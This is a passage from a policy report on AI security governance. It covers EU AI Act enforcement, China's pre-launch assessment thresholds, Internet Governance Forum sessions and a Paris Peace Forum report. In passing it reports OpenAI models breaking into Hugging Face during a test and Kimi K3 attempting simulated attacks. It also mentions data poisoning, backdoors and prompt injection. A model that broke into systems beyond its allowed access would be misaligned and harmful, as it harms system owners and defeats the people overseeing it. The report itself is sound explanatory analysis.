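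One set of questions concerned security, independent evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

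The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Before then, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained of Europe's "silence" about the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident.

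Officials have presented enforcement more gently to companies. One told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue", and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes Virkkunen on the legal certainty the Act gives innovators. Pressure from Washington is another reason for caution. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

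Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU rules on privacy and network security. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt the provider more than a fine. His prediction about orders and fines is plausible, but so far the only formal step reported against model providers has been requests for information. The AI Office has not publicly shown that it can evaluate a frontier model itself, and no court has decided what level of security is "adequate".

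## China's security assessment before public launch

In China, a company usually has to pass a security assessment and file its service with the internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a developer can put a frontier model on the market before any official has examined it. Unlike the ETSI standard and Article 15 of the EU Act, the Chinese assessment sets numerical pass marks. Nearly all of them concern the content of a model's output, and the model's resistance to attack gets much less attention.

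### The 2023 measures and the 2025 standard

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in July 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define that phrase, but most public chatbots seem to fall under it. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that use AI only internally.

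The measures contain no numerical test criteria. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements in February 2024 and later made them a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) provides an English version. The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, universities and a research institute of the police ministry, but no consumer or civil society group.

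The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, and a company may formally decline to follow it. But its introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

In 2026 the government extended its rules to new kinds of product. Rules for AI that imitates human companions took effect on 15 July and forbid designs that aim to replace real social contact or make users dependent. On the same day, the regulator announced that seven services running on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, had completed their filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Two weeks later the government's planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

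### The assessment step by step

A company that trains its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Check each data source.** Before collecting text from a website, dataset or supplier, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use the source. If 31 of 500 sampled forum posts broke the rules, for example, the share would be 6.2% and the company would have to leave the forum out. It takes another sample after collection.
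2. **Filter the data and test the result.** For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items, and software checks at least 10% of the total. At least 96% of the first sample and 98% of the second must be acceptable.
3. **Write the tests.** The company needs a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke harmful answers, 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. It updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.
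4. **Test the answers.** People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and software does the same. Each check must find at least 90% of the answers free of every listed risk. The score covers the model's own output, before any filter has changed it.
5. **Test the refusals.** The company draws at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
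6. **File the service.** The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials also test models themselves, including on questions about politics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024).
7. **Keep checking after launch.** The company monitors what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and repeats its own assessment after important updates.

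The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text of the standard. The refusal rates and the 96% and 98% thresholds for training data appear only in an appendix of reference methods, so an official might accept a different test for them.

A company that builds a product on another company's filed model follows a shorter process. It registers the product with the local CAC office and must display the model's name and filing number. In the running example, the vendor of the bank's chatbot would probably use this process in China. The standard also lists financial information among the uses that need protection suited to the level of risk.

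### A provider that fails twice

Suppose a Chinese company trains its own chatbot to answer bank customers' questions. The table shows three rounds of an invented assessment, with the company retraining the model after each failure.

| Test | Pass mark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable training texts, out of 4,000 | At least 3,840 | 3,868 | 3,868 | 3,868 |
| Acceptable answers, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 938 | 951 | 947 |
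| Refusals, out of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 279 | 291 | 288 |
| Refusals, out of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 9 | 21 | 12 |
| Result | All four | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the first round, the model answers too many questions it should have refused. The company trains it to be more cautious, and in the second round it refuses 21 harmless questions, perhaps about Chinese history or a customer's health. Failing a single test makes the model non-compliant, regardless of its other scores.

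The second refusal test keeps a model from passing the easiest way, by refusing anything political. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject. The company therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing a whole category. If a company writes a bank of exactly 2,000 questions with only the required 20 on each of the seven ways of violating other people's rights, such as defaming them or exposing private information, those 140 questions make up 7% of the bank. A model that answered all of them badly and everything else well would score about 93% and pass.

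Companies can also fail without learning why. In 2024, Euronews reported that one company had told the Financial Times its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork. The national standard, introduced since then, gives companies a published target but doesn't specify what officials will ask in their own tests.

### What the assessment counts as security

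The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. The drafters titled their standard "Basic security requirements" in English, but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text deals more with preventing accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. Neither English word conveys what is on the list of 31 risks that the question bank must cover.

| Group | Risk types | Minimum questions | Examples |
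|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
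| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers about medicine or finance |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | |

The company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes.

Only three of the 31 types are mainly about protecting the state: subversion, national security and image, and separatism. Many other governments also restrict some of the other material on the list, though "false and harmful information" could cover a lot of political speech. The keyword library focuses more on politics. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight types in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other three groups.

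In practice the political share seems to have been even larger. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, at least ten times the minimum in the standard. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The figures came from unnamed people familiar with the process and may have changed since.

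None of the 31 types covers an attack on the AI system itself. The standard deals with those attacks in separate duties:

- Companies must audit their development tools and code for vulnerabilities.
- They must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any they find.
- They must monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks.
- They must keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

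An assessor checks most of these by reading policies and records. The reference methods don't include attacking the model, and they set no pass mark for resisting an attack. The data checks wouldn't make up for this. A sample of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, and even if it included one, the gibberish in it would not count as illegal or "unhealthy".

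The list also has no separate type for a model's ability to help hackers or weapon makers. Questions about hacking could come under "other content prohibited by laws", but a company may write just 50 of them, and a question bank can't measure whether a model can break into a network. The US bills on compulsory testing focus on that danger. Because of this gap in the standard, a Chinese company could satisfy it with a model like Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting simulated attacks.

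### Filings, refusals and penalties

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), its notice of 20 November, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October, and that local offices had registered 955 applications that call filed models. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These are counts of services, so they don't show how many models or companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

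The notice omits the number of applications that officials rejected or companies withdrew, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. A rejected company could correct its model and reapply, as the company that spoke to the Financial Times did.

Penalties for breaking the rules come mainly from other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws don't set a penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked for not meeting Chinese requirements.

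The largest known enforcement effort began in April 2026, when the CAC started a campaign against services that hadn't filed, weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Merits & Tree. They also removed nine open datasets that broke the rules. The total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products had skipped the assessment. Huawei has since added a check for filings to its app store, which gives developers another reason to file.

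On 6 December the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported on its 2026 inspections of services that had filed or registered. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) describes the main findings. More than 60% of the inspected firms had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services had not followed China's general cybersecurity protection scheme. One leading developer had left the training and qualifications of its data labellers entirely to suppliers, although the standard requires companies to train and assess labellers. Police also found weak passwords, prompt injection and leaks of confidential information.

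The bureau didn't say how many firms it inspected or how it chose them, so the 60% may not apply to the whole industry. Still, the report comes from the Chinese state and concerns services that had already been through the process. The police concluded that most operators focused their protection on reducing wrong output from models. This is predictable when the assessment measures answers numerically but reviews technical protection on paper.

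Police also found that many companies thought a model's filing covered any product built on it. In IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau tells these companies that they must register and assess their own services, and calls filing "an entry procedure, not proof of security" (translated from Chinese).

### What the rules do to models and companies

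Researchers agree that Chinese chatbots follow the official line on politics, but it's harder to tell how much of this comes from the assessment. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with accounts set to New York and simplified Chinese. The chatbots reproduced official wording on questions about one-party rule or the current leadership. But a company might train its model to do this because of the assessment, older censorship laws or caution.

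A model that refuses political prompts may also refuse many other requests, so refusals need a comparison too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to separate political refusals from a general tendency to refuse, comparing four Chinese and four US models on 58 political prompts and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The design is sound, but eight models is a small sample. They can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even the most lopsided result possible would occur by chance about one time in 70.

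Training data may matter as much as any test. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 articles, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. The standard's data rules could have a similar effect because companies must drop sources with too much prohibited content. Many foreign news sites would probably fail on political grounds, while state media would pass.

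The effect on companies that get through looks moderate. Beijing's authorities offer applicants individual guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which puts the number of filed models in the city at 216 in February. Two months is about twice the longest review in the voluntary US scheme, and large companies can spread the cost of writing thousands of questions over many products more easily than small ones. The rising number of filings suggests that the rule hasn't stifled the industry, but it doesn't show how many companies gave up before applying.

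CSET (2025) doubts that Chinese companies will follow the strictest parts of the standards while racing to release new models. The police findings support that doubt. CSET also notes that the standards body has become less open and often publishes its texts late. For example, officials issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025 but did not put it online until the end of June.

### How China presents its approach abroad

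At home, the Chinese central government justifies the rules as a balance, promising "equal emphasis on development and security". The measures also encourage Chinese organisations to help write international rules for generative AI. Abroad, Chinese officials talk less about testing and more about fairness between countries. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

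TC260, the committee behind the domestic standard, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is closer than the standard to what security specialists elsewhere discuss, covering attacks on models, the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of human control. It is guidance without pass marks, so its requirements for companies on these dangers are weaker than the domestic standard's requirements on political content.

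In July 2025 China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include shared work on safety, open-source development and support for the UN's AI bodies. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That argument appeals to governments that have no frontier developers and no seat in the G7. The G7's cyber agencies wrote the list of parts for AI systems among themselves.

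The US government took the opposite view that month in its AI Action Plan, which called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies on the grounds that China was using them to promote its own rules and surveillance standards. Critics of Chinese chatbots add that people outside China also receive the political answers that China's domestic rules require. China's official reply is in the 2023 initiative, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs and tells suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they operate. This reply would be more convincing if the initiative also required companies to remove the political training from the models they offer abroad.

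On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Merits & Tree, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The digest describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation, coordinated governance and spreading the benefits of AI, and mentions no plan to require members to test models.

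## Security proposals at the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on digital policy, has no regulatory power over companies or governments, whereas Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their assessment. Speakers at the IGF have called for baseline requirements, security testing and security conditions in public purchasing. Some of these proposals appear in the official summaries, usually in vaguer form, but there is no clear evidence that any led to a standard or a law.

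### Who attends and what comes out

The UN Secretary-General convenes the Forum, and governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups take part. The United Nations describes the Forum's purpose as dialogue and the exchange of good practice. The June 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, drew over 9,000 people from 165 countries to more than 260 sessions, according to CADE's *The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2025 Summary Report* (2025).

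The Internet Governance Forum's nearest thing to a collective result is a set of "Messages" for decision-makers. According to the *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024), the organisers of each session chose their own takeaways and calls to action. The secretariat drafted the Messages from these and published the draft for comment before issuing a final version. Organisers therefore have a lot of influence over which parts of a session reach the secretariat.

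The Forum used to work under temporary mandates. At the close of the December 2024 meeting in Riyadh, Vint Cerf, the chair of its leadership panel, argued that it had to earn permanent status by producing more concrete results (Digital Watch, *Closing Ceremony*, 2024). On 17 December 2025 (ITU, *WSIS+20 Review*), the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a text that made the Forum permanent (CADE, *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*). The decision ends the need for renewals but doesn't let the Forum make rules.

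### The Kaspersky workshop in Riyadh

On 18 December 2024 the Russian security company Kaspersky hosted a 90-minute workshop called "Cybersecurity in AI: balancing innovation and risks". Yuliya Shlychkova, its vice president for public affairs, spoke alongside three outside experts:

- Allison Wylde, a university lecturer and member of the Forum's policy network on AI;
- Melodena Stephens, a professor at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai;
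- Sergio Mayo Macías, who manages innovation programmes at the Technological Institute of Aragon in Spain.

In their proposal for the Internet Governance Forum session *IGF 2024 WS #31 Cybersecurity in AI* (2024), the organisers wrote that companies should assess the security risks of the whole AI system, build security in from the design stage, protect every part, and keep reviewing their measures. They also wrote that industry should have an institutional process for sharing information about AI incidents.

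Kaspersky then launched its own guidelines for companies that build on or use somebody else's model. Kaspersky (2024) lists eight principles, and incident-sharing between companies is not one of them. In the running example of a bank that buys a chatbot from a vendor, the bank and the vendor would do roughly the following:

1. Train staff and managers in the risks.
2. Work out how someone might attack or misuse the chatbot.
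3. Secure the cloud servers with measures such as encryption and two-factor login.
4. Check outside suppliers, and load models only from file formats that can't run code.
5. Test the chatbot on the bank's own kind of data and monitor its performance.
6. Defend it against poisoned data and prompt injection.
7. Patch the software regularly.
8. Check that the system complies with laws such as the EU AI Act.

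The guidelines set a baseline that includes some testing. Nobody checks whether companies follow them, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Shlychkova wanted governments to adapt and promote them nationally, as the UK and Germany do with basic cyber security advice.

Kaspersky justified the guidelines by claiming that existing standards mostly covered foundation model development or general risk management, which left a gap for companies using existing models. The gap was smaller than Kaspersky claimed, because the NCSC had already written its 2023 guidelines mainly for such companies. Singapore had also published guidelines two months before the workshop, covering AI systems from planning to disposal, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

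### Arguments, comparisons and doubts

The official captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Cybersecurity in AI* (2024) are rough, but they record more disagreement than any of the summaries. Shlychkova argued that AI is software and that no software is completely safe. She said ten basic steps would make a company "at least 80% more secure" but didn't explain where the figure came from.

She also cited a Kaspersky survey of security professionals in which 76% reported more cyberattacks on their companies over the previous year and 46% believed that most of those attacks involved AI, according to Fonarev in *Cybersecurity in AI*. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

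Wylde compared companies' rush into AI with people driving cars before driving licences existed. She recommended "zero trust", which means verifying every person, program and source of data before letting it into a system. She also argued for baseline security. Training works for about 80% of people, she said, but the rest will always click on malicious links, so companies should build systems that stay secure when they do.

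Mayo Macías put more of the burden on suppliers. He said nobody could expect people to install "the antivirus for AI", so security has to come by default. Kaspersky's guidelines put training first, although Shlychkova also argued for security by design.

Stephens was the most critical speaker. She objected that frameworks such as those from ISO, the international standards body, let each organisation decide the scope for itself. Some firms respond to ISO's 93 security controls by writing 93 policies that nobody reads. She also wanted more discussion of trade-offs, such as national security against privacy, and less talk of "risks". Her objection about scope applies to Kaspersky's guidelines too, because companies have to tailor them to each AI system.

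An audience member from a security firm pointed out that an AI system can answer the same request differently each time, so a weakness that seems fixed may return. He added that companies that pay for reports of security flaws refuse reports of bias. Shlychkova replied that large companies had taken years to accept vulnerability reports at all, and that Kaspersky uses human experts as well as several models that check one another.

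Her reply describes a sensible defence but doesn't help someone decide whether a vendor has fixed a flaw. For the bank's chatbot, a tester would have to repeat the same attack many times before and after the fix and compare success rates.

Other questions came from African officials and engineers. A participant from Uganda asked for tools to check open datasets for poisoning. Shlychkova offered to put him in touch with Kaspersky's experts and said European auditors were still trying out their methods. Christelle Onana of the African Union's development agency (identified in Digital Watch's *WS #31 Cybersecurity in AI*, 2024) asked how to carry out a continental AI strategy when African countries have such different rules. Stephens suggested countries decide which markets they want to sell to, because that would determine whose standards to match.

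### What the summaries kept

The workshop's rapporteur was Dmitry Fonarev, a public affairs manager at Kaspersky. The table compares the discussion with his session report and with the Riyadh Messages.

| In the room | Session report | Riyadh Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shlychkova urged a voluntary baseline for companies using others' models | Kept, with a prediction that the guidelines "will be instrumental" | A general call for "baseline cybersecurity standards", with no mention of the guidelines |
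| Wylde doubted that countries could harmonise their AI rules | Doubt credited to Stephens; governments urged to work towards harmonisation | A call for "clear and unified standards", with a note on the obstacles |
| Wylde recommended zero trust | Kept | Left out |
| Stephens objected that companies set their own scope and that talk of risk hides trade-offs | Left out | Only general calls for balance |
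| A security firm said that fixed weaknesses can return and that companies refuse reports of bias | Left out, though the report supports audits of integrity and fairness | Left out |

The session report also misstates Wylde's view on measuring trust. Fonarev wrote that she had advocated "more quantified and measurable indicators", but she had argued that statistics don't suit something as subjective as trust, and that people should agree on what they mean by it before trying to measure it. A rapporteur has to condense, and these changes may be innocent. But someone who read only the report would think the panel was more confident about measurement and harmonisation than it was.

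The organisers had planned an "impulse paper" to summarise the discussion and collect more feedback. Fonarev's later article on Kaspersky's website repeats most of the session report. By March 2025 the guidelines were also on Bitpipe, a library of vendors' marketing material, which offers Kaspersky's *Guidelines For Secure Development And Deployment Of AI Systems* (2025) as a free eBook that requires a login.

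### What it means that a vendor was the host

Kaspersky sells help with several of the measures it recommended. Kaspersky's *Goals and areas of work* advertises threat analysis, searches for malicious functions hidden in models, audits of compliance with AI rules, and contributions to industry standards. The workshop proposal also used the company's branding term "cyber-immunity". Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, gave a plenary speech on that theme at the same meeting (captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Immunity The Future of the Digital World* (2024)).

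Kaspersky's commercial interest doesn't make its advice bad. Most of the measures also appear in the UK code, and anyone can use them without buying anything from the company. Kaspersky also disclosed on the session page that all the speakers had contributed to the guidelines.

The choice of speakers matters more. All four had worked on the document, so they were unlikely to argue that it was unnecessary or too weak, or that companies selling the models should take more responsibility. No one spoke for consumers. Kaspersky also wrote the takeaways that the secretariat used. Any organiser at the Forum, including a campaign group, has the same advantages, so a session report is better evidence of what the host wanted to say than of what the participants agreed.

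### Security through procurement and labels

The Internet Standards, Security and Safety Coalition (IS3C) is one of the Forum's "dynamic coalitions", which work on a subject between annual meetings. It began in 2020 and wants companies and governments to adopt existing security standards faster, according to its *Annual Report for 2025*. It focuses mainly on internet-connected products such as cameras, cars and meters, and considers AI as a component of those products.

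IS3C and two other coalitions held a joint session in Norway on 24 June 2025. Its moderator, Wout de Natris, argued that sellers should be responsible for securing their products, but that buyers end up with this responsibility. He asked the audience to imagine driving a new car down a mountain while the seller runs alongside offering brakes and a steering wheel as extras. In Riyadh, Shlychkova had instead placed responsibility on those who deploy open-source models, telling a questioner that they "need to own security".

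João Falcão Moreno of IS3C supported de Natris's point with two cases, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition Session Safety and Security Learning the hard way* (2025). In 2015 Jeep recalled 1.4 million cars because attackers could take over the brakes and steering. In 2024 a flaw in Kia's online system would have let a stranger register someone else's car in his own name, then locate and unlock it. The Jeep case shows that a seller sometimes does pay for poor security, but only after the cars have been sold.

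The speakers favoured several instruments:

- **Procurement.** Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa wanted governments to use their buying power to raise standards.
- **Labels and certificates.** Jutta Croll of Germany's Digital Opportunities Foundation supported them, but said vulnerable users would need somebody to explain them.
- **Parts lists.** Matthias Hudobnik, who works in data protection at Europol, called for software bills of materials and secure updates. He also warned that AI components bring data poisoning and decisions that are hard to explain.

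Orembo acknowledged a weakness in the procurement argument. Few governments use existing purchasing standards, and some may lack the staff or money to do so, according to Digital Watch's *Dynamic Coalition Collaborative Session* (2025). She wanted standards bodies to plan a standard's implementation while they are still writing it. Croll cited a precedent from the United States, where federal purchasing rules on accessibility for disabled people changed what suppliers sold.

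Jonathan Cave, an economist, preferred to let suppliers depart from the standard if they could show that their product performs as well as it requires. That would leave room for new methods, but the buyer would have to judge whether two products are equally secure. He also doubted that anyone could hold a person responsible for a device that learns, because nobody may be able to explain what it did.

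The main disagreement in Digital Watch's summary is over whether quantum computers are mostly a threat to security or could also help defend networks. The summary needs some care because it gives the launch date of an IS3C report, for example, as 27 December, while the date in the captions is 27 June.

A procurement rule would help the bank mainly if larger buyers adopted it first, since one bank can rarely change how a big supplier works. A label might help small banks that can't afford an audit, but it would suit a camera better than a chatbot because a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot after receiving the label.

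### When civil society ties security to rights

Two days later, a workshop called "Cybersecurity Odyssey" dealt more directly with human rights. Osei Keija of the Ghana Youth IGF, a national forum for young people, told the workshop that "Security without human rights is brittle", according to Digital Watch's *WS #193 Cybersecurity Odyssey Securing Digital Sovereignty Trust* (2025). Lily Edinam Botsyoe, a doctoral student from Ghana, used a story to make the point that policies fail when the people who have to live with them had no part in making them. In the story, a researcher mended a spider's web with thread, and the spider returned and tore the whole web down.

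The link to rights affects AI security in practice. Under the European standard, for example, the bank must log what users of its chatbot do. The logs help investigators after an attack, but they may also contain customers' questions about debts or illness. Someone concerned with rights would ask how long the bank keeps them and who may read them.

Participants disagreed about whether new rules are needed. Samaila Atsen Bako of Code for Africa saw no need to "reinvent the wheel" and said the problem was uneven adoption of existing frameworks, such as NIST's. Bolutife Adisa, an information security specialist, wanted new duties, including compulsory threat modelling for critical infrastructure and zero trust by design for AI systems. He also wanted governments to test AI systems in controlled environments, as the UK and Singapore do.

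Bako also said a regulator could take an existing guide as a baseline and enforce it, so both men accepted some compulsion but disagreed about whether new requirements were needed. Bako added that criminals work at the speed of light and law enforcement at the speed of law, which favours enforcing an existing text because it is quicker.

Other sessions in Norway used "security" in a different sense. In one, speakers from a UN disarmament institute, Microsoft and the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed AI in international security, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*.

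*Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025), the official summary of the Norway meeting, calls for "security-by-design mandates" and warns against "privacy-washing", meaning empty promises about privacy. Speakers at the Odyssey workshop had used that unusual term, so the message probably drew on their session. The summary omits the compulsory threat modelling and does not specify who would impose the mandates or on whom.

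Another message says that technical standards can affect people's rights and calls for support so that civil society and non-engineers can help write them. Such support would matter at ETSI, which listed no civil society organisations among the participants in its AI security standard.

### Whether any proposal became a rule

Kaspersky's guidelines and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* overlap, probably because security specialists tend to recommend the same measures rather than because the guidelines influenced the code. The government published the code six weeks after the Riyadh workshop, but its consultation on the draft had closed four months before the workshop. The code credits that consultation and the NCSC's guidelines.

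The phrase "baseline cybersecurity standards" in the Riyadh Messages is also weak evidence. It appears in a message about cybersecurity in general, under the heading of critical infrastructure, and could have come from any of several sessions.

IS3C has a better claim to practical results, though not on AI. It planned to present its work to policymakers as IGF policy recommendations, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Standards, Security and Safety Coalition (IS3C)*. At the 2024 meeting, de Natris and Dutch officials also promoted Internet.nl, a free tool that checks whether a website or email service uses modern security standards. Brazil has built its own Portuguese version, and in Norway supporters launched an international community around the tool, according to Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #96 Empower the Global Internet Standards Testing Community*.

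A tool spreads more easily than a recommendation because a government can use it without first reaching an agreement with others. An equivalent tool for AI would be harder to make. A website either uses a given encryption standard or it doesn't, but a chatbot may resist some hidden instructions and follow others.

Ideas may also spread without leaving a record. An official could hear a proposal at the Forum and use it at home a year later without mentioning its source. That possibility is a fair argument for holding such meetings, but it is not evidence that a particular proposal succeeded.

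### Plans for Nairobi

The next meeting will run from 14 to 18 December 2026 in Nairobi and online, under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The organisers expect over 9,000 participants from more than 165 countries, according to APC (2026), a network of civil society groups that work on digital rights.

The Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the programme, has approved four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. These networks work all year and can hold consultations and publish recommendations, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparations begin as MAG approves four policy networks*. The advisory group is also considering merging the policy network format with its Best Practice Forums, which collect practical experience. That could tie proposals more closely to the implementation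 problems that Orembo and Stephens described.

AI security is within the scope of both the AI network and the cybersecurity network. They could divide the work, with one looking at what developers should do and the other at attacks, or each could leave the subject to the other. APC's members plan to raise topics that received little attention in the Kaspersky workshop, including a gender perspective on cybersecurity, protection for women who defend human rights, and the views of poorer countries on AI.

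## Security proposals at the Paris Peace Forum and the New Delhi AI summit

Governments have negotiated over cyberattacks for more than 20 years, and speakers in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva argued that AI policy should build on that experience. Their argument works well when people use AI to attack others, but less well when a model causes harm that nobody planned.

### Who backed the Paris report

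The Paris Peace Forum, an organisation that brings governments, companies and non-profits together to work on international problems, prepared a report for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The report, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), offers international cyber policy as a "blueprint" for AI. It concentrates on attacks carried out with AI and leaves malfunctions aside.

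Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure supported the report with money and staff time. Trend Micro and WithSecure sell security products, and Microsoft sells security products and AI. Employees of Cloudflare, Fortinet, Google Cloud and Palo Alto Networks also contributed, as did experts from Interpol, the UN's disarmament research institute, universities and think tanks.

Some of the recommendations suit the sponsors. Rice and Lindsey Curtet think that wide use of AI in cyber defence can offset much of the added risk, and they want more investment in it. They also want rules for people who misuse models, because they think current policy focuses too much on developers. But they favour compulsory reporting too, which would create work for Microsoft. The 50 respondents to their survey, mostly from Europe and North America, leaned further towards regulation. Most thought their own jurisdictions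 regulated AI too little, and compulsory audits were among their most common requests.

### Four practices to carry over

| Practice | In cyber policy | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | UN members have agreed 11 voluntary norms for how states behave online, including protection for critical infrastructure | A state that used an AI agent to attack a hospital would breach an existing norm, so negotiators would need new ones only for gaps |
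| Incident reporting | Many countries have moved from voluntary to compulsory reports of breaches | Developers would report breaches, vulnerabilities and attempts to use their models in attacks |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish | Companies, research institutes and governments would test models together and prepare defences before they publish a weakness |
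| Capacity building | Donors, including a World Bank trust fund, help poorer countries improve their defences | The same funds, and new ones for AI, would also pay for AI-based defences |

Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest five steps for deciding whether a risk needs a new agreement. Officials would check whether an existing framework covers the risk, judge how well its measures work, look for gaps, compare the cost of adapting the framework with that of starting again, and then choose between the two.

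The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with 76 parties, already covers criminals who break into a bank's computers, even if they use an AI agent to do it. The gaps are mostly practical, since the agent may work much faster than police forces can exchange evidence. Adapting the existing system seems sensible.

If a developer's model broke into the bank during a test, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the method could not get past its first step, because computer crime law generally requires intent and nobody intended the break-in. Rice and Lindsey Curtet anticipated part of this problem. They warned that an AI agent's actions might come from unintended behaviour, and that very autonomous agents would require governments to rethink what counts as responsible conduct online.

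### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

Vulnerability disclosure assumes that the maker can fix the flaw, which is true of the software around a model but perhaps not of prompt injection, as David C warned. Keeping a flaw that can't be fixed secret for three months wouldn't help the developer remove it. Publishing early might be better, so that a bank, for example, can limit what its chatbot is allowed to do.

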